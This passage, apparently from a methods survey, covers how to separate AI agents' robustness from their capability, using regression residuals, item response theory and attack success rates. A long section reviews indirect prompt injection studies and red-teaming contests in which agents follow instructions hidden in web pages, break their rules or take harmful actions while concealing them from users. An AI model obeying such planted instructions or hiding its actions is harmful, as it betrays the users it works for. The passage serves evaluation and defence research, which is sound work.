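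The cap creates a false link between capability and robustness, because the better agent gets a higher ratio even though neither agent lost any performance under stress. Quadrupling the number of runs halves this bias. The bias is also smaller when tasks differ in difficulty, because an agent's results vary less on tasks it nearly always solves or nearly always fails. An evaluator can measure the bias by calculating the capped ratio between two sets of clean runs, or avoid it by leaving the ratio uncapped.

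### Models that are not independent

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence, but models from one developer often share training data, methods or even weights. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on regional knowledge in 91 languages. Four of them were variants of one small model, Tiny Aya, and scored between 34.9% and 37.0% on questions in the original languages and between 40.7% and 43.5% on English translations. On a graph of one score against the other, the four points would nearly overlap.

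If each developer contributes *m* models and the residuals of any two models from the same developer have a correlation of ρ, a group of *N* models carries about as much information about an average as

*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Twenty models from five developers, with a ρ of 0.5, are worth 20 ÷ 2.5, or eight. Small groups are unstable enough even without this problem, as Wang and colleagues found when a trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models vanished among 18.

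One solution is to include families in the statistical model. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues predict whether a model answers a question correctly from the logarithm of its size, the test condition and the interaction between them. They allow each model family to have its own average and its own effect of size. Ignoring the families would make the intervals around these effects too narrow.

Linguists have the same difficulty, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a model with separate components for language families and individual languages. In one analysis, two grammatical features are positively correlated across families, but it is unclear whether they are also correlated within families. Similarly, a study of AI models might show that developers with more capable models also have more robust ones, without showing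 that a developer's next, more capable model will be more robust than its last.

### Intervals for residuals

The uncertainty of a residual comes from the scatter of the reference models, their limited number, and the distance between the new model's clean score and theirs. With *n* reference models, the 95% range for the stressed logit of a new model with clean logit *x* is

prediction ± *q* × *σ* × √(1 + 1 ÷ *n* + (*x* − average *x*)² ÷ *S*).

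Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the reference models' residuals in logits, calculated with *n* − 2 as the divisor. *S* is the sum of the squared distances of the reference models' clean logits from their average. The value *q* comes from the *t* distribution and is 2.36 for nine reference models.

Predictions based on the published APEX-Agents scores have wide ranges. For Claude Opus 5, a line fitted to the other nine agents predicts a stressed score of 63.4%, with a range of 26% to 89%. Its actual score of 68.2% is well within that range, so the residual of +4.8 points doesn't show whether the model is unusually robust, unusually fragile or neither.

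DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 47.0%, which is below the range of 59% to 93% predicted from the other nine agents (the central prediction is 80.7%). If it were the only model of interest, a result this extreme would have a probability of about 1.2%. But it stands out because it is the furthest of the ten models from the fitted line, and the chance that at least one of ten would be this extreme is roughly 11%. An evaluator who had suspected this model in advance could therefore be much more confident that it is unusual than one who noticed it in the results.

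These ranges treat the agents as independent, so the next step is to leave out whole developers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a residual of +16.7 points against the other nine agents, but this falls to +7.6 when V4-Flash, from the same developer, is also left out. More than half of V4-Pro's apparent robustness came from comparing it with V4-Flash's weak result.

Resampling by developer turns this idea into an interval:

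1. Draw developers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original group. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the reference models from each developer drawn, as many times as that developer appears.
3. Refit the baseline and recalculate the residual of the model under judgement.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the residuals.

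This range shows the uncertainty in the baseline. It doesn't include noise in the judged model's own scores, so the evaluator should also resample the tasks. The range is also crude when there are few developers. The ten agents come from seven developers, so about a third of the draws would contain no DeepSeek model, and the resampled residuals would fall into clusters depending on whether V4-Flash was included. In a group this small, listing the results with each developer left out in turn is more informative.

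### A model of every task and run

The methods so far reduce each model to a clean score and a stressed score. An alternative is to predict every individual success or failure. Let *z* be 0 for a clean run and 1 for a stressed run. The logit of the probability that model *m* solves task *i* is

*θₘ* − *bᵢ* − *z* × (*δ* + *uₘ*),

where *θₘ* is the model's ability, *bᵢ* is the difficulty of the task, *δ* is the average effect of stress, and *uₘ* is the extra effect of stress on model *m*. A positive *uₘ* means that the model is more fragile than average.

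Suppose a model has an ability of 1.2, and stress lowers its logit by 0.8, which is the average effect of 0.5 plus an extra 0.3 for this model. On a task with a difficulty of 0.2, its logit falls from 1.0 to 0.2, so its chance of success falls from 73% to 55%. On an easier task with a difficulty of −1.8, its logit falls from 3.0 to 2.2, and its chance of success falls from 95% to 90%. The drop is 18 points on one task and 5 on the other, but the effect in logits is the same because task difficulty cancels out when one logit is subtracted from the other.

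The *uₘ* are assumed to follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of τ, which the analysis estimates from all the models together. This shrinks each estimate towards the average:

shrunk effect = raw effect × τ² ÷ (τ² + squared standard error).

Suppose a model loses 0.6 logits more than average and τ is 0.3. With 25 tasks run once in each condition, the standard error is about 0.59, so the estimate shrinks to 0.12. With ten runs of each task, the standard error falls to about 0.19 and the estimate becomes 0.43. The model's estimated loss therefore stays close to the average until there is enough data to support a large difference.

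In this form, *uₘ* is a model's drop on the logit scale relative to the average drop. Adding a term *γ* × *θₘ* inside the brackets allows stronger models to lose systematically more or less, and *uₘ* becomes a residual from a fitted baseline. Because the analysis estimates *θₘ* together with its uncertainty, luck on the clean test does not flatten the baseline as it does in ordinary least squares. For the same reason, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that separate a true score from its measurement.

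### Item response theory for language models

Without the stress term, the equation is the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. Exam designers use it to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes how researchers now apply it with language models as the students. Exam designers also check for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for one group of students than for another of equal ability. If clean and stressed runs are the two groups, a task shows differential item functioning when stress makes it harder by more or less than the average *δ*.

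Recent studies of language use models similar to the full stress model. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives each model a separate ability for each language but keeps one difficulty for each question. The difference between a model's abilities in two languages then doesn't depend on how hard the questions are, just as *δ* + *uₘ* doesn't. This approach assumes that translation doesn't change a question's intrinsic difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests that assumption by checking whether individual questions become harder or easier in translation, after accounting for the overall difficulty of the language. An evaluator can allow for such differences in a stress test by adding a separate stress effect for each task.

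Other studies use parts of the approach. *RIDE* (2025) uses item response theory to estimate how hard maths problems are, so that it can make them harder. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a related model to a single AI system, treating prompt templates as draws from a common distribution. This lets it estimate from few trials how much the system's performance varies with wording.

With shrinkage, modelling individual tasks gives a finite estimate even for a model that solves every task or none, whose ordinary logit is undefined. It also allows comparisons between models that attempted different tasks, as long as enough tasks overlap. It compares each stressed result with the clean result on the same task, so a hard set of tasks doesn't distort the estimated effect of stress.

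The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong from weak models equally well, which is often false. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) rejected the assumption on all eight of the safety benchmarks it examined. Within each benchmark, the most discriminating prompts were roughly ten times as discriminating as the least. The usual remedy is to multiply ability by a separate discrimination parameter for each task, but language model studies have many tasks and few models from which to estimate these parameters. The study therefore used prior distributions to keep the estimates within plausible limits. It also fitted each half of the models separately to check that the results agreed.

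The equation also assumes a single ability. If an agent is good at searching and bad at spreadsheets, its overall ability is a poor measure of its skill at the tasks that a fault in the spreadsheet tool affects. Adding more abilities can address this, but the estimates may then vary between training runs. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches using results from 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions. When the software learned each model's abilities as unnamed dimensions, the correlation between training runs was about zero, and aligning the dimensions raised it only to between 0.10 and 0.43. When each dimension was tied to a named skill in advance, the correlation was 0.96.

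A more detailed analysis also cannot make up for a shortage of models. With ten independent models, even perfect measurements of their stress effects would leave a 95% interval for τ of about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. This matters because τ determines how strongly every model's estimate shrinks. τ is even less certain when some models come from the same developer, unless the equation includes a separate effect for each developer. If one model really is far more fragile than the rest, shrinkage will understate its fragility, so its raw clean and stressed scores should appear beside the shrunk estimate.

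## Attack success rates and capability

Stressors such as tool timeouts and clumsily worded requests don't depend on which model is being tested, but an attacker can keep changing tactics until something works on a particular model. This is one reason accuracy under attack need not follow the lines that fit many other stressors. Greater capability can also raise or lower an attack's success rate. A strong agent may notice the attack, or it may carry out the attacker's instruction more competently, while a weak agent may resist only because it cannot carry out the instruction.

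Most of the evidence concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email, file or other material that an agent reads while working for someone else.

### Four rates and their denominators

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets a system to do what the attacker wants. Three other rates help to interpret it:

- Task success without attack is the share of ordinary runs in which the agent completes the user's task. This is the clean score.
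- Task success under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. This is the stressed score.
- The success rate among valid outputs is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacked runs in which the agent produced a usable answer or action.

The attack success rate and the task success rate under attack do not have to add up to 100%, because an agent can complete both the attacker's task and the user's, or neither.

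Suppose two agents each face 100 attacks.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a usable action | 40 | 95 |
| Successful attacks | 12 | 19 |
| Attack success rate | 12% | 19% |
| Success rate among valid outputs | 30% | 20% |

The weak agent has the lower attack success rate, but in 60 of its runs it did nothing that could have helped or harmed anyone. If its developer fixes the fault behind those runs and the agent obeys attackers in the same share of working runs as before, its attack success rate will rise from 12% to 30%.

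The 30% figure assumes that attacks would have succeeded as often in the lost runs as in the usable ones. Without that assumption, the weak agent's rate could be anywhere from 12%, if all the attacks in the 60 lost runs would have failed, to 72%, if all of them would have succeeded. The strong agent's range is only 19% to 24%, which lies inside the weak agent's, so these counts alone don't show which agent resists attacks better. On InjecAgent, where the share of usable outputs fell as low as 38.7%, the widest such range would be 61 percentage points.

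### Incapacity mistaken for resistance

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) collected instructions to AI systems that people had placed in real web pages, mostly where human readers would not see them. The study asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages in four formats, each page with a different injection. An attack succeeded if the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page. The last column below is a new calculation that leaves out the errors.

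| Format of the page | Attack success rate | Errors | Success rate among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. Some models failed before producing any usable output because the HTML code and server responses were too long for them. The warning is sound, but these failures explain little of the difference in success rates between formats, because excluding them raises the lowest rate only from 0.2% to 0.3%. A better explanation, also from the study, is that the longer formats contain clues that an instruction is hidden, while in plain text the instruction looks like part of the article.

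The correction matters slightly more when comparing models by size. Attacks on small open-weight models succeeded in 50 of 1,200 runs, or 4.2%, which rises to 5.0% when the 195 errors are excluded. The rate for closed-source models stays below 0.7% with or without the correction. Small models were the most vulnerable even before the correction. A model's limited ability protects it only when the attacker's goal is hard for it, and many of the injected instructions were easy to follow, such as returning random numbers or telling a story.

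A model can also notice an attack without resisting it. Closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and small models in 4.8%, but in six runs a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

An agent may produce a usable output and still be unable to do what the attacker wanted. For example, it might click the right button on a page but be unable to complete the payment form that the attack depends on. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each attack with a harmless task that requires the same interaction with the page, and counts a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent can complete the paired task.

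The researchers also varied the harness, the software that lets a model read web pages and operate a browser. Attacks on the open-source harnesses succeeded 32.55% of the time overall. The harness, the model and the combination of the two all had statistically significant effects on the success rate, so a rate measured in one harness doesn't describe the model in general.

Pairing doesn't remove every effect of capability. As with any task solved on a single clean run, an agent that passes the paired test may fail the same interaction the next time by chance, and that failure will count as a defence. Pairing also bases a weak agent's rate mainly on the easier tasks, because the ones it fails in the paired test are excluded. Wu and colleagues report that their main findings held when they tested the effect of this missing data.

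### Two public competitions

Competitions test models against people who adapt their attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, each with its own tools and rules. Participants tried to make the agents break those rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 violations.

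More capable models, as measured by GPQA, tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different attack success rates. Zou and colleagues conclude that there is little or no consistent relationship between capability and vulnerability. They also caution that o3's attack success rate may have been inflated because it joined the contest late, after participants had practiced on other models for weeks.

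*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest limited to indirect injections. The contest had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

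The correlation between attack success and GPQA Diamond scores was −0.31 (*p* = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are consistent with either a strong protective effect of capability or no effect.

Dziemian and colleagues find that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Within the Claude family, success rates fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a baseline fitted to all 13 models would not show this kind of pattern.

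Requiring concealment also makes the outcome depend partly on capability, because hiding an action from a user takes skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. But this skill doesn't simply increase with capability. Among the Claude models, 41.9% of Haiku's harmful actions met the other criteria, compared with 23.7% of Opus's. Reporting the two rates separately would show whether a model resisted the instruction or followed it and failed to hide the evidence.

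The denominator can change a rate as much as the choice of model. Participants in the later contest could try an attack many times and submit only the attempts they wanted judged. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of 67,634 submissions. In the earlier contest, 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts, but Zou and colleagues report an average rate of 12.7%, probably because they divide by user sessions. Someone who compared 12.7% with the later contest's 3.2% could mistake a change of denominator for a large improvement in security.

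### Attack success and task success in the same runs

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both attack success and task success, so their results show how much the two can differ. They gave 19 models 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a program, and command-line access to an isolated computer. They hid 56 attacks in files, program output and other material that the agents would read, using each attack only on tasks with a suitable place for it. This produced 26,220 attacked runs without added defences. A language model judged whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack influenced its actions.

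| Model | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Retention ratio | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 1.02 | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.8% | 0.95 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 92.5% | 69.3% | 0.75 | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 13.8% | 0.79 | 29.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 0.70 | 8.4% |

GPT-5's retention ratio showed no loss, although attacks succeeded in more than a quarter of its runs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it often treated the injected instructions as a necessary part of the job and did what both the user and the attacker wanted. Attacks rarely achieved their goal against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its task success fell by 22.4 points. The attack success rate is more useful to a company worried about stolen passwords, and task success to one worried about interrupted work.

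The first three models in the table have the same clean score, but their attack success rates range from 12.6% to 41.9%, so clean task success cannot explain the difference. However, each clean score comes from only 40 runs, so the models' underlying abilities may differ.

Across models, attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The graph of this relationship leaves out three models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. A new calculation from published scores gives a correlation of +0.07 between attack success and task success without attack, across the 18 models that have both scores. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero with so few models.

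Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but this is another case where inability looks like resistance. A spending limit cut the model's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as robustness.

Comparing two scoring methods gives another hint of how capability affects the results. Besides using the judge, the researchers checked for concrete traces of a successful attack, such as stolen files or altered credentials. Llama 3.2 3B's attack success rate was 29.9% by the judge but only 16.2% by the traces, while GPT-5's was 26.3% and 25.8%. The smaller model therefore looks more vulnerable than GPT-5 by the judge but less vulnerable by the traces. Perhaps it often began to follow the attacker's instruction but failed to finish. The scoring methods also differ in other ways. The traces gave a higher rate than the judge for GPT-5.4 (19.6% against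 12.6%), and a comparison with human raters found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

### When more capable agents do more harm

Some researchers have found that capability makes agents easier to exploit. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) built five teams of agents for jobs such as planning trips and writing software. They instructed one member of a team to steer the others into one of 238 harmful actions while appearing to do its normal work. Each member took a turn as the adversary, and an attack counted as successful if any of them got the others to take the harmful action.

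Larger models were often more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 67.6% of the time against Llama 8B and 81.7% against Llama 70B; the rates were 62.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 75.5% for GPT-4.1. Models that produced better plans, articles and code also tended to have higher attack success rates. Qwen3, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 40.1%.

In this design, the attacker runs on the same model as its targets, so replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B makes both the attacker and the targets more capable. Two further tests used the same malicious text for every model. When the researchers added it to the user's request, Llama 70B's attack success rate was still 12 points higher than Llama 8B's, compared with 14 in the main test. When they placed it in a tool's output, the difference shrank to 3 points. A stronger attacker therefore can't fully explain the larger model's higher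 rate, at least for this pair of models.

One way to reconcile the conflicting findings is to split an attack into three steps:

attack success rate = chance of meeting the instruction × chance of following it × chance of carrying it out.

Suppose a weak agent gets far enough into its task to meet the attacker's instruction 60% of the time, tries to follow it in 50% of those cases, and succeeds in 40% of those attempts. Its attack success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. A strong agent meets the instruction 95% of the time, tries to follow it in only 25% of those cases, and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. Its attack success rate is 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.9, or about 21%, so it does more harm even though it resists the instruction more often.

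When the attacker asks for something easy, as in many of the web pages that Khodayari and colleagues collected, nearly any model that follows the instruction can carry it out. Attack success then depends mostly on whether the model follows the instruction, and attacks succeed more often against weak models. When an attack requires many steps, ability matters more, and attacks can succeed more often against stronger models. Taking more steps may also give an agent more chances to encounter the attack. Among Nguyen and colleagues' models, those that took more steps on ordinary runs tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. However, the correlation disappeared among runs by the same model, so the length of a run may not be the cause.

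### Attackers and attempts

An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that resists 99% of attack attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. For a model that resists 95%, the chance is 99.4%. The second model is five times as likely to fail on a single attempt, but only about 1.6 times as likely to fail at least once in 100.

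Zou and colleagues saw the same narrowing when they tested 19 models on a selection of attacks from their contest. After one query, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. After ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Ranking models by their ten-query rates would therefore hide most of the threefold difference seen after one query.

Real attempts aren't independent, so an evaluator shouldn't use the formula to extend a rate from one attempt to many. In the later contest, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, an average of about 324 per scenario. At a 0.5% success rate, independent and evenly spread attempts would be expected to succeed at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. Participants succeeded in 13 of the 37, or 35%, probably because successes were concentrated in the easier scenarios.

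Using the same attacks on every model keeps the number of attempts equal, but the results still depend on which attacks are chosen. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and repeated them on all 13 models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the most vulnerable model in the contest, but 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Nova 1 Premier. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus. A collection of mostly attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look safer than they would be against a determined attacker.

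The attacker's ability can be measured when the attacker is also a model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, with up to 25 attempts per request, and found that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For each target, the gap between the two models' capability scores predicted the logit of the attack success rate, although some early Llama models were more robust than their scores suggested.

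An evaluator can include both models in the baseline function:

logit(expected attack success) = *a* + *b* × target's capability + *d* × attacker's capability.

If only the gap between attacker and target capability matters, *b* and *d* are equal in size and opposite in sign. Estimating them separately requires attackers and targets to vary independently. In Nöther and colleagues' main test, the attacker and target are always the same model, so only the sum of *b* and *d* can be estimated. That sum could be positive even if the target's own capability makes attacks less likely to succeed. The sign of a residual also changes meaning here, because a target with a lower attack success rate than predicted is more robust than expected.

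### Reasoning time and the older trade-off

Researchers tried to protect image classifiers from attack mainly through adversarial training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) notes that this training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and requires developers to know in advance which kinds of alteration to train against.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. On many tasks with clear rules, attack success fell towards zero as reasoning increased, but it did not fall reliably for harmful requests where the rules left room for interpretation. In some tests, attack success rose at first. Zaremba and colleagues link this rise to earlier evidence that a model sometimes needs a minimum amount of computation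 to follow the attacker's instruction.

The competitions give weaker evidence that reasoning improves robustness. Zou and colleagues found that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated their selected attacks on Kimi K2, the success rate was 30% with reasoning and 35% without.

Reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so the capability score and the attack test should use the same reasoning setting. Dziemian and colleagues switched reasoning off for ten of their 13 models but took most of the GPQA scores from Epoch AI's published results. If some of those scores came from runs with reasoning on, they would overstate how capable the models were during the attack test.

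## When capability and robustness cannot be separated

Longer reasoning can make a model both better at ordinary tasks and harder to attack. Many changes to a model affect both capability and robustness, and an evaluator may be unable to credit part of the gain to robustness. The reason may be the definition of the capability, the skills that recovery requires, the effects of training, or the models available for comparison.

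### Capabilities that include robustness by definition

If a model knows the capital of France, it should give the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the name of the French capital city?". *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) uses this example to distinguish knowing a fact from memorising a sentence that states it. On this view, rewording a question is a better test of knowledge, so adjusting the result for knowledge would leave nothing to measure.

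*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) supports this view with a thought experiment about a model that picks every word at random. The model could produce any correct answer by luck, but few people would say it was able to answer questions. Having a capability therefore requires success across a suitable range of questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar inference about a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests, which gives the tutor good reason to doubt that the student understands arithmetic.

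*Hallucination-R1* (2026), however, examines cases in which a model answers the original question correctly but a paraphrase wrongly, and suggests that the model may hold the fact but fail to give it reliably. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 facts right in at least one of five wordings, and 60 right in all five. If one correct answer is enough, 90 facts count as known and 30 of those as fragile, but if all five are required, 60 count as known and none as fragile. The higher count also includes lucky guesses, since on a four-option test, pure guessing would get 76% of questions right at least once in five tries.

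*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) applies similar counts to agents that attempt each task four times. The ceiling is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once, and the floor is the share it solves every time. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks out of ten has a ceiling and a floor of 90%. If stress makes it fail three of those nine on every attempt, both fall to 60%, which looks like lost capability. If stress instead makes it solve each of the nine on some attempts but not all, the ceiling stays at 90% and the floor falls to zero, which looks like lost reliability.

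In one altered version of the study's tasks, the ceiling fell for all 13 models. But the ceiling can fall even when an agent can still do a task. If stress cuts the agent's chance of success from 50% to 20%, the probability of at least one success in four attempts falls from 94% to 59%.

### Recovery that uses the same skills as the task

Rabanser and colleagues describe a research agent whose search tool returns an error and whose next web page fails to load. A robust agent tries again, switches to another search engine and notes in its report that a source was missing. A brittle one treats the error as "no results found", gives up or invents the content. Working around these failures takes planning, which the agent also needs when its tools work. Better planning will therefore raise both its capability and robustness scores, and controlling for a capability index that measures planning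 will remove much of what makes the agent robust from the adjusted score.

An evaluator can sometimes isolate the skills involved by supplying part of the solution. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that work with images and text. For a step *X* that depends on earlier steps, it defines

capability(*X*; *a*) = probability that the model gets *X* right when the evaluator puts the earlier steps in state *a*.

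Natural capability is the result when the evaluator supplies no earlier answers, intrinsic capability is the result when the supplied answers are correct, and resilience capability is the result when they are false.

Suppose a model has to read two numbers off a chart and add them. It succeeds 60% of the time unaided, 95% when given the correct numbers and 20% when given false ones. The rise to 95% shows that its main difficulty is reading the chart, and the fall to 20% shows that it seldom checks what it is given. Another model might also score 95% with correct numbers but 70% with false ones. The two models then add equally well but differ in how they handle bad information. But a model can reject the false numbers only if it can read the chart, so its robustness still depends partly on that capability.

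### Training that improves both

Suppose a developer trains an agent to check its tools' replies. The agent's stressed score rises from 45% to 60%, and its clean score rises from 60% to 70% because checking also catches ordinary mistakes. If ordinary agents lose 15 points under stress, the expected stressed score for a clean score of 70% is 55%, so the trained agent has a residual of +5 points. The training added 15 points under stress, but the adjustment attributes 10 of them to capability.

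The residual shows whether the training helps with faults more than with ordinary work, but a company deciding whether to pay for it should count all 15 points. Replacing the clean score with a capability index doesn't solve the problem if the training also raises the index.

### Models that don't vary in the right way

Robustness and capability may be distinct even when evaluators can't separate them using the available models. If a developer's more capable models have all had more training against faults, evaluators can't tell by comparing them whether capability or that training raised their scores under stress.

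Suppose an evaluator predicts scores under stress from a capability index and the amount of fault training, and these two predictors have a correlation of *r*. The standard error of each estimated effect is then 1 ÷ √(1 − *r*²) times as large as it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95 it is 3.2 times as large, so the evaluator needs about ten times as many models for the same precision. At a correlation of 1, the two effects cannot be estimated separately, however many models the evaluator tests.

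Noise can also hide real differences between agents. On Toolathlon, the residuals of Xu and colleagues' ten agents were all under 3 points, and a stressed score of 18% from 300 independent runs has a sampling error of about 2 points.

### The case that accuracy explains consistency

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest empirical case against treating robustness as a separate quality. It argues that once a model has mastered a task, it answers consistently however the task is presented.

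They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where a model judges whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA. The others were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MMLU, MMLU-Pro and RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges other models' answers. They asked each question in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures. Output consistency is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in all 24 configurations.

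Across the 54 model-dataset combinations, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy went with 1.05 extra points of consistency. On IMDB, for example, the models were 95–97% accurate and 81–94% consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness may need less separate attention, and that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks.

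The 92.4% combines differences between models with differences between datasets. In a new calculation from the published accuracies, differences between dataset averages account for about 87% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between model averages account for only about 5%. If all nine models were equally consistent on any given dataset, and consistency rose linearly with the dataset's average accuracy, accuracy would be unrelated to consistency within each dataset but would still explain about 87% of the pooled variance in consistency. That is also the most it could explain without any association within datasets. The reported figure is higher, so more accurate models tend to be more consistent on the same questions, but the pooled figure doesn't show how strong that tendency is.

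Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also use results from ToRR, a benchmark of ten datasets about tables, where performance and robustness had a correlation of 0.91 at the dataset level. They print scores for 14 models on two of these datasets, from which the correlation within each can be calculated. It is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions, where most models do well, and −0.11 on FinQA, where the best model scores only 47%.

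One model accounts for most of this difference. Llama 3.1 8B scores 4% on FinQA but has the highest robustness score, 0.63. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies, and the scores of a model that nearly always fails can't vary much. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation on FinQA is 0.61.

The models were also far more consistent than a random baseline, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take as a sign that high accuracy alone doesn't explain their consistency. The baseline assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every question. At 92% accuracy, it predicts a consistency of 0.92²⁴, or about 14%. But a model that always answers the same 92 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the rest has the same accuracy and a consistency of at least 92%. Beating the baseline may therefore show only that some questions are easier for a model than others.

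Two of OpenAI's open-weight models provide the clearest counterexample. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b had a consistency of 78% and gpt-oss-20b had 56%, although their accuracy differed by only one point. With 100 questions, the standard error of the 22-point consistency gap is at most about 7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU, the larger model was again much more consistent, but it was also 6 points more accurate. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge such differences but consider them modest beside the overall trend, though a 22-point gap would matter to a company choosing between these two models.

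The study covers only small changes to prompts and settings. Its limitations section lists strong attacks and tool use as out of scope, so the result may not carry over to agents.

### The redundancy objection

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that measuring reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a perfect model, since a model that is always right is also always consistent, just as a perfectly accurate classifier can't make more errors about one group of people than another. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that harder benchmarks will keep replacing the ones agents master. Two agents with the same accuracy can also fail differently. One may always fail the same tasks, which a company can identify and guard against, while the other fails unpredictably.

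The objection that capability and robustness cannot be separated holds only if "capability" already includes success under stress, and then it is true by definition. Otherwise, a perfect clean score does not guarantee good performance under stress. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect on NoLiMa's short texts but lost about 30 points on long ones.

However, their own measures don't show that reliability is independent of capability. They describe all twelve metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but, as the CIFAR-10 results showed, dividing by clean accuracy doesn't make a metric independent of it unless the baseline passes through zero.

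Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score has a similar weakness. An agent with the same chance of success on every task scores 0.04 at 60% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%, while an agent that never succeeds scores 1. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but some of that consistency may be consistent failure, so the finding may not show that consistency is separate from capability. They suggest that consistent failure is likely why some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

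### Matched pairs and interventions

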